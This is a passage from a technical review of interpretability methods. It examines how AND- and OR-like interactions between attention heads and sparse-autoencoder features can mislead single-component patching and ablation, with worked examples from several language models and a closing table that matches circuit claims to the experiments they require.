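Attribution graphs do not show how features interact by changing attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues hold these patterns fixed at their values from the original run, both when drawing the graph and when testing it. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It does not show why attention went to the earlier "Sally", which depends on a match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Even a joint ablation would miss this AND if the attention pattern stayed frozen. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap when Haiku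 produced the opposite of "small". The "antonym" features seemed to act on "large" by changing where heads attended, so the graph could not show one of the circuit's crucial interactions.

The other is an OR made by suppression. By default, the graphs show only active features, so they omit a "can't answer" feature that other features have switched off. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would turn on. They found the features in the Michael Jordan case by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

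### Dependencies that come from the dictionary

Heads and neurons are parts of the model, but features come from a dictionary that researchers train afterwards. A different dictionary can split the same activations into different features and so change which components appear to depend on one another.

Feature splitting is one cause of false ORs. A larger dictionary tends to replace a general feature with several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In another example, three features responded to the word "Digital" and promoted the same later features. If part of their combined output is enough to activate a later neuron, removing one feature does nothing, but removing all three breaks the behaviour. The three features then look like an OR, although the model may contain only one concept.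 Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand and intervene on the whole group, which avoids the false OR but also hides any real dependency within the group.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a more extreme case. In many models, a few very large activations put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Common types of SAE reconstruct this direction from several features that each point partly along PC1 and partly elsewhere, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel out.

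In their simplest example, two features lie at equal angles on either side of PC1 and together reconstruct it exactly. Their formula gives the squared error after removing one or both features. The errors shown here, for several angles, are scaled so that removing both gives an error of 1.

| Angle from PC1 | Error without one feature | Error without both | Joint ÷ sum | Apparent structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
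| 0° | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | OR-like |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Additive |
| 60° | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | AND |
| 80° | 8.3 | 1 | 0.06 | Cancellation |

The activation is the same in every row, and only the dictionary changes. At 80°, removing one feature does far more damage than removing both, because the removed feature no longer cancels the other's stray part.

Both distortions appear in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan removed the 50 most important features one at a time and then all at once. They repeated this for the part of each feature's contribution along PC1 and for the part outside it. They measured effects as increases in the model's loss, in nats per predicted token.

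| Part removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.504 | 5.652 | 1.03 |
| Part along PC1 | 0.276 | 4.433 | 16.1 |
| Part outside PC1 | 5.072 | 1.982 | 0.39 |

The whole contributions look additive only because two large deviations offset each other. Along PC1, removing any one feature's share does little damage, but removing all the shares does a lot. This looks like a strong OR among 50 features, although each is supplying part of the same direction. Outside PC1, removing the features together does much less damage than the single effects predict, as expected if the parts of their contributions outside PC1 cancel. The ratios are approximate because jointly ablating the whole contributions exceeded the range of the original number format, so Delisle and Tan had to use another.

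Training a second SAE is a useful way to check that features recur, because we are unlikely to learn much about the model from a dependency between two features that disappear on retraining. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Delisle and Tan largely solved this problem by removing the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

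A dictionary can also contain an AND that the model does not compute. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a model that takes the absolute value of each input separately, so the inputs do not interact. When 5% of the training data was one repeated example, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0, the transcoder learned a feature that fired on those three inputs together, and the features for the separate inputs no longer responded to the example. The transcoder learned this extra feature because training favored using few features at a time. Changing one input in the original model would reveal the error, since only one output would change. Olah also largely removed the false feature by training the transcoder to match how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs.

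Reconstruction error can also make the joint effect too small, because if the error still carries some of a concept, the behaviour may survive the removal of every feature for that concept. A good overall reconstruction score does not rule this out. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. Discarding the error avoids this problem but damages the model before the test begins. All four runs should therefore handle the error the same way, and the intact run should be compared with the unmodified model.

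### What joint interventions have found

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) ran the most thorough test, in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token position and kept 384 random combinations of them, holding the reconstruction error fixed. They fitted a formula for the model's behaviour to 256 of the combinations and tested it on the other 128. They did this for six behaviours, including indirect object identification, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B.

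An additive formula ranked the unseen combinations well, with an average correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair raised the correlation to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 model-behaviour settings. Most of the effects were therefore close to additive, with small but consistent interactions.

However, if each feature has an even chance of being kept, the best additive formula leaves only a third of the variance unexplained even for a perfect two-feature AND or OR. That share shrinks further when other features also affect the score. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2%, which rules out a dominant AND or OR on a typical prompt but not a minor one. The measure also squares the interactions, so it doesn't distinguish ANDs from ORs. The signs of the fitted pair terms would show which type was more common.

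Ma and colleagues also rotated the 16 directions at random within the space they span, which kept their total the same. The unexplained share rose in all 18 settings, reaching 12% in the Mistral example. The model and the information under study had not changed, so part of what looks like interaction depends on how the dictionary divides the activations. SAE features seem to divide them better than randomly rotated directions do.

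Interactions also depend on the size of the intervention. Halving contributions instead of removing them brought the effects closer to additive in eight of nine settings. When 16 published steering directions were added to Llama-3.1 8B in various combinations, the additive formula left 64% of the variance on a set of exam questions unexplained. Including pair terms reduced this to 39%. Steering pushes a model further from its normal activations, so interactions found by steering may not occur in ordinary use.

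One study, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), removed the two features most specific to French, separately and together. In some layers, removing both raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate increases. This result is OR-like, although the paper calls it synergy. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were about additive. Because loss is a curved scale, large damage, as in French, can produce an excess. But the damage to Spanish was also large in some layers and stayed additive, which counts against curvature as the full explanation.

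In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked Gemma 2 2B features in neighbouring layers when their activations rose and fell together across a prompt. The linked features formed modules for concepts such as China and relations such as "capital city". On a prompt about China's capital, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating the China module reduced this to below 5%, and ablating the capital city module reduced it to 6.4%.

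Here the excess must be negative, even without a joint run. The two losses sum to more than 180 percentage points and the joint loss cannot exceed 97, so the excess is about −85 or lower. This is AND-like in probability, but the explanation proposed for "Austin" also applies. Without the China module, the model favoured other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw, so the capital module may just raise the logits of all capitals.

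Deng and colleagues ran joint interventions when steering, ablating the module for the prompt's concept or relation and amplifying another. The last column shows the success rate expected if the two swaps succeeded independently.

| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
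| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

The two swaps hardly interfered with each other for country facts, which is good evidence that concept and relation can be changed separately. But a success rate for new answers does not measure how the original modules depend on each other.

Other joint experiments lack a necessary comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine features together cut accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The nine features clearly matter as a group, but the drop could come from one feature, nine additive ones or an OR. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing any two of three features broke the model's explanation of an engine. Suppressing any one of them twice as strongly also broke it, which suggests that the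 total amount of suppression mattered more than the pairing.

*PolySAE* (2026) builds AND-like terms into the dictionary by multiplying pairs and triples of features. The strength of these terms, which comes from the dictionary's weights, shows which combinations help to reconstruct activations. Showing that the model's behaviour depends on them would still require an ablation.

### A comparison from cell biology

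The most direct tests of feature pairs and triples come from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated all seven combinations of the features in each of eight SAE feature triples and measured later features across 200 cells per triple. An earlier study by Kendiukhov had tested 20 pairs. The joint effect was typically 0.74 times the sum of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 times for triples. In the triple experiment, 4,703 of 5,000 measurements on later features were below the sum, 290 were about equal to it and seven were above it.

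Kendiukhov concludes that the features are highly redundant and that the model has no logic gates requiring several of them at once. But if the features could substitute for each other, their joint effects would exceed the sum of their individual effects. An AND would make the joint effects smaller than the sum, with a ratio of ½ for a perfect pair and ⅓ for a perfect triple. The measured ratios lie between those values and 1, so they could reflect partial ANDs, or features that carry overlapping information or partly cancel each other.

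The results may not show an interaction. Elsewhere in the paper, Kendiukhov measures effects with Cohen's d, which divides an average change by a standard deviation. Suppose two ablations have equally large effects that add exactly but vary independently from cell to cell. Removing both doubles the average change but increases its standard deviation only by a factor of √2. The joint d is then √2 times each single d, so the ratio of the joint d to the sum of the single d's is √2/2, or 0.71. For three features the ratio is √3/3, or 0.58.

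These are very close to the measured 0.74 and 0.59. If Kendiukhov scored the combined ablations this way, additive features could explain nearly all of the apparent redundancy. Comparing the average changes before dividing by the standard deviation would show whether they do.

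## What AND and OR structure means for single-component circuit claims

Researchers usually find circuits by testing components one at a time and keeping those with large effects. From these tests they conclude that a head is not involved in a behaviour, that it is necessary, that a few heads account for some share of the effect, or that they have found the circuit. When components depend on one another, each of these conclusions can be wrong for a different reason, and each needs a different further experiment to check it.

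### "This head is not involved"

If ablating a head doesn't change the model's behaviour, the rest of the model can produce that behaviour without it, at least on those prompts and with that replacement value. The head may still contribute to the behaviour in the intact model.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this mistake to the definition of causation behind ablation. Under the counterfactual theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, and by the counterfactual test neither throw counts as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has the same structure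 as a symmetric OR.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. This is preemption, and Mueller gives backup heads as an example. Ordinary ablation finds the primary head only when the backup compensates partially. If the backup compensates fully, ablating the primary changes nothing, so ablation misses both heads, not just the backup as Mueller claims.

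Mueller argues that missing even a few components in a large search could matter, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. Mueller suggests ablating active components, injecting high activations into inactive ones, and keeping any component that passes either test. This extends patching in both directions beyond matched prompts, but it can still miss a gate that feeds a gate of the other type.

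### "This head is necessary"

A large drop after a single ablation is stronger evidence, provided the score has not hit a floor and ablating matched control heads lowers it less, a comparison Huang recommends. It supports the claim that the intact model needs this head on these prompts. An AND would produce such a drop, but so would a chain or a large additive contribution.

Showing that a head is necessary for a task does not show that the head is specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including arithmetic, IOI and science questions, in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Those circuits were found with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method; a second method gave a difference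 of 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. These components are necessary for IOI but not specific to it.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. A claim that a component is necessary for a task therefore needs a comparison with other tasks and a check on how many prompts the claim holds for.

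Researchers sometimes infer that component A is necessary for an output because the output depends on B and B depends on A. Mueller points out that this inference is invalid. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a head could activate a later head and also trigger something that cancels the later head's effect.

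The inference is safe if every path from A to the output passes through B, and if A can put B into any of its possible states. Transformers rarely meet the first condition because the residual stream also carries A's output past B.

The opposite mistake is to discard every component that has no measurable effect on the output. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. It included a feature for "the next number" that had no incoming connections, so nothing in the circuit explained how the model computed it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed features for individual numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. A test that measures only effects on the final answer can therefore miss components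 that are important steps in computing something.

### "These heads account for so much of the effect"

Giving a head a share of the effect assumes that it contributes a fixed amount. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the usual patching score also includes the head's interactions with the rest of the model.

Their argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the intermediate steps that carry it. The score from noising is the natural indirect effect, which researchers intend to measure only what passes through the patched component. But information also travels around the component, through the residual stream and other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the bypass.

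Let Y(M, B) be the model's score when the component M and its bypass B each carry clean or corrupted values. Noising and denoising M then measure

- natural indirect effect (noising) = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)
- pure indirect effect (denoising) = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

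The natural indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The interaction is the same term as in the four-run test, except that the whole bypass replaces the second component.

The table shows results for some of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs with ABC prompts as the corrupted version. Effects are in logits, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets.

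| Head | Role | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 0.294 (12) | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | −0.473 (142) | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | 0.378 (10) | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 |
| 9.0 | Backup name-mover | −0.024 (128) | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 (2) | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 |
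| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.451 (7) | 0.001 (62) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.249 (144) | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 |

The effects of the three name-mover heads add up to 0.20 logits under noising and 4.48 under denoising. Ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, so the name-movers' total is 5% of that drop under noising and 122% under denoising.

The effects of a group of components can also look additive even when the components interact. The individual noising effects of all 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66 logits, not far from their joint effect of 4.75, because AND-like and OR-like interactions partly cancel. Interactions are easier to see in smaller groups. On the greater-than task, ablating the second MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the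 sum of the separate effects, 0.891.

#### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that three things limit the interaction: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the rest of the model curves between the four states. In symbols,

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature),

where δ_M and δ_B are the two changes. If either change is zero, or if the later layers simply add the two effects together, there is no interaction.

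Similar prompts therefore tend to give similar rankings in both directions. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ in a single word, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads correlate at 0.996. The correlation is only 0.513 on the greater-than task, and it can be much lower in larger models, at 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on greater-than and 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI. These correlations include every head, so some of the disagreement may come from the arbitrary order of heads that have little effect.

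Tracr turns a short program into a transformer with a known circuit, which researchers use to check their methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs, so good results on these models are weak evidence that a method can handle AND and OR dependencies.

#### Why the obvious remedies fail

Ranking heads by denoising excludes the interaction, so it can miss heads that work almost entirely through interactions. In the IOI circuit, noising places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising leaves out eight of them.

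Choosing more similar prompts also shrinks the interaction, but it can hide the same heads, as happened with swapped names. Treating many heads as one unit doesn't help either, because units also interact. For example, the heads outside the IOI circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. Its sign is informative on the IOI circuit, where it is negative for the name-movers and positive for the heads that detect the repeated name. But the interaction does not identify a head's partners. Only joint ablation revealed that the backup heads differ in how they respond to losing the name-movers. Four backup heads that behave like name-movers have negative interactions, yet ablating the name-movers changes the effect of three of them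 by no more than 0.02 logits. Head 10.2, another backup, has an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name-movers are ablated.

#### Whether an effect carries over

Circuit explanations often reuse a head's measured effect to predict what happens when another head changes. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether single-component patching can justify this. Suppose A feeds B. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output, and when the experimenter patches B, A stays clean. The experimenter never observes a changed A together with an independently chosen output for B, so two theories that disagree only about such states fit the data equally well.

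For idealised components joined by straight-line connections, a formula for two components with terms up to the third degree has ten coefficients, but single-component patching supplies only seven independent constraints on them. With five components, it supplies 16 constraints on 56 coefficients. The shortfall was less extreme in 185 runs on three language models, where single-component patching always gave some information about every term. Even so, the interaction predicted from each connection was usually much easier to detect with joint patching.

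Kadu and colleagues then tested the assumption directly on S-inhibition heads (A) and name-movers (B). They ran the four-run test but held the name-mover at its clean output when they patched only the S-inhibition head. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name-mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. The largest change in a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction in all eight sentence templates, although its comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

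The experiment shows that once the name-mover and S-inhibition outputs are fixed, the rest of the model combines them almost additively. It does not show that the two kinds of head work independently, because S-inhibition heads normally influence what the name-mover writes, and the experiment held that fixed. The AND-like dependency between them probably lies in what the name-mover writes.

### "This is the circuit"

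Calling something "the circuit" for a behavior implies that there is only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. The count of 85 includes circuits that differ only by a harmless extra connection, so it overstates the number of different mechanisms.

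The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should demonstrate it. They also note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, though it matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses.

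#### Two circuits with few shared connections

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Both circuits had to perform the task with every other connection set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, though that is about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would share.

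The removal test suggests that this is not an OR between whole circuits, although it looks like one. If the circuits were substitutes, the model should be able to use the second after losing the first. Instead, removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or other parts of the model interfere when they are not set to zero. Removing the first circuit but keeping the shared connections would help to decide between these explanations. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task, which made this drop in accuracy more likely.

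Each circuit can evidently perform the task alone, but this doesn't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that both support the task when the model runs normally.

#### The three-connection circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a circuit of only three connections that, on its own, chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. They then removed these connections from the full model.

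| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

An experimenter who removed one connection at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing any two breaks the behaviour, so each pair looks like an OR. But these results measure accuracy, which can hide a large loss of confidence until the model's preference flips. Logit differences for the same eight states would show whether the connections interact or their effects just add up until the answer changes. The pattern also can't come from this one route alone, because removing any one connection already cuts the route.

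Head 10.7 is central to the circuit, which is surprising because it is a negative name-mover, and ablating it in the intact model improves the logit difference by 1.249. It probably helps in the circuit because zeroing its other inputs prevents it from attending selectively. It would then spread its attention evenly and suppress each name in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher logit. If so, the three connections can solve the task by counting names, which is not how the intact model solves it.

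Whether a circuit needs at least one of the three connections depends on the prompts. When Chen, Jin and colleagues searched across both word orders ("Mary and John" and "John and Mary"), they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy that avoided all three. They did find sparse circuits that avoided all three when they searched for each word order separately.

#### Substitutes, prompts or the search

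Two searches can return different circuits because the model has OR structure, meaning components that can substitute for each other. They can also return different circuits without OR structure, because the prompts differ or the search makes arbitrary choices.

Search order alone can cause large differences between circuits. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer, the circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in every run. The choice of method can matter more than the choice of task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits of heads and MLP layers that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

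*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests how prompts affect the circuits found for a copying task, in which the model has to repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence. It compares 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using prompts grouped into bands by how common their tokens were in the training data. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had an overlap of 0.366, so nearly all of the variation was already present within a single band. Repeated searches within a band used new prompts, so that variation could come from either the search or the sample of prompts.

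The differences between bands also had little effect on what the circuits did. When the researchers added connections found in only one band to a core shared by all bands, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests correctly found different mechanisms. The tests could still miss very small differences, or differences between features inside the same component.

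OR structure and search noise are often connected, because a search that removes one connection at a time must choose arbitrarily between two substitutes. To check for this, a researcher can compare two circuits, identify the connections unique to each, and remove those two sets from the full model, separately and together. If the sets are substitutes, removing either one will do little damage, and removing both will do much more. If removing both also does little damage, the connections were probably unnecessary.

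### Proposing groups by co-activation

Since nobody can test every set of heads, researchers need a way to propose groups that takes little compute. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, starts from the idea that heads in a circuit tend to be active together. For each prompt, Xu records the largest attention weight in each head and notes whether it is above that head's median. Heads that tend to go above their medians on the same prompts form a cluster. Xu then ablates one cluster and compares the damage with the damage from ablating five random sets of the same size.

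The clusters passed this test in two models of about a billion parameters, on both artificial and natural text. They failed in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parts. The clustering found a statistically significant group of heads, but ablating those heads improved the model's predictions. Heads can be active together because they respond to the same input, even if they don't contribute to the task.

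The clearest cluster was five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B, tested on repeated sequences. Ablating them raised the loss by 1.853, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from the same layer. But the intact model predicted only 1% of the tokens correctly, so this is weak evidence about a working copying circuit. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer raised the loss by 1.776, which Xu takes as a sign that the five account for essentially all of the layer's contribution. The other eleven heads could still matter in the intact model if they depend on the five, as in an AND.

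Passing the test shows that a group matters, but not whether its members can replace one another, work only together, or contribute additively. Co-activation doesn't distinguish these cases either. It ranked the IOI backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did, but Gong and colleagues found that ablating the heads co-activation selected matched the effect of ablating the documented backups much less closely. The next step after a group passes is to ablate its parts separately.

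### When testing one component at a time is enough

Single-component patching is still a sensible place to start, because it takes far fewer runs than testing every pair. Gradient approximations need even less compute, but Ye's results on sorting show that they can rank components badly.

Patching single heads also finds most of the IOI circuit. In the results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 19 of the 26 circuit heads are among the 26 with the highest noising scores. Four of the other seven have large negative effects, so a ranking by absolute size would find them too. The last three, all backup heads, are among the top 16 under denoising. Patching each head in both directions would therefore have put every known member of the circuit on a shortlist, along with some other heads, but it would not have shown how the members work together.

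Most substitutes are only partial, so ablating one alone usually has some effect. Mueller concedes that the effects of components that do the same thing in a neural network usually add together, and that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The nearly additive result for name-movers with fixed outputs and the small interactions among most SAE features also suggest that substitution is usually partial.

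Missing a few components is tolerable when looking for heads to study, but not when trying to remove a behaviour, because one missed substitute may keep it going. Where prompts are similar enough for the model to respond almost linearly, single-component effects may be enough. Comparing noising with denoising takes little compute and helps check for near-linearity, although a small difference is not conclusive because interactions can cancel out.

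The table matches each claim with the evidence it needs.

| Claim | What a single-component result supports | Experiment the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| "This head is not involved" | The rest of the model can manage without it on these prompts | Patch it in both directions with several corrupted prompts, then ablate it again with the known important heads already removed |
| "This head is necessary" | The intact model needs it on these prompts, with this replacement value | Repeat with a second replacement value, matched control heads and other tasks |
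| "This head matters because it feeds that one" | The first head affects the second | Corrupt the first head while holding the second at its clean output, and measure how much damage disappears |
| "These heads account for so much of the effect" | How much each head matters while all the others are intact | Ablate them together, report the joint effect beside the sum of the single effects, and repeat in the other direction |
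| "This head's effect stays the same when another head changes" | The head's effect while the other head is clean | Run all four combinations of the two outputs, fixing both outputs each time |
| "This is a circuit for the task" | Which components to consider including | Run the circuit alone, then remove it from the full model |
| "This is the circuit for the task" | Nothing about whether other circuits exist | Repeat the search with new seeds, prompts and methods, then remove the parts that differ, separately and together |
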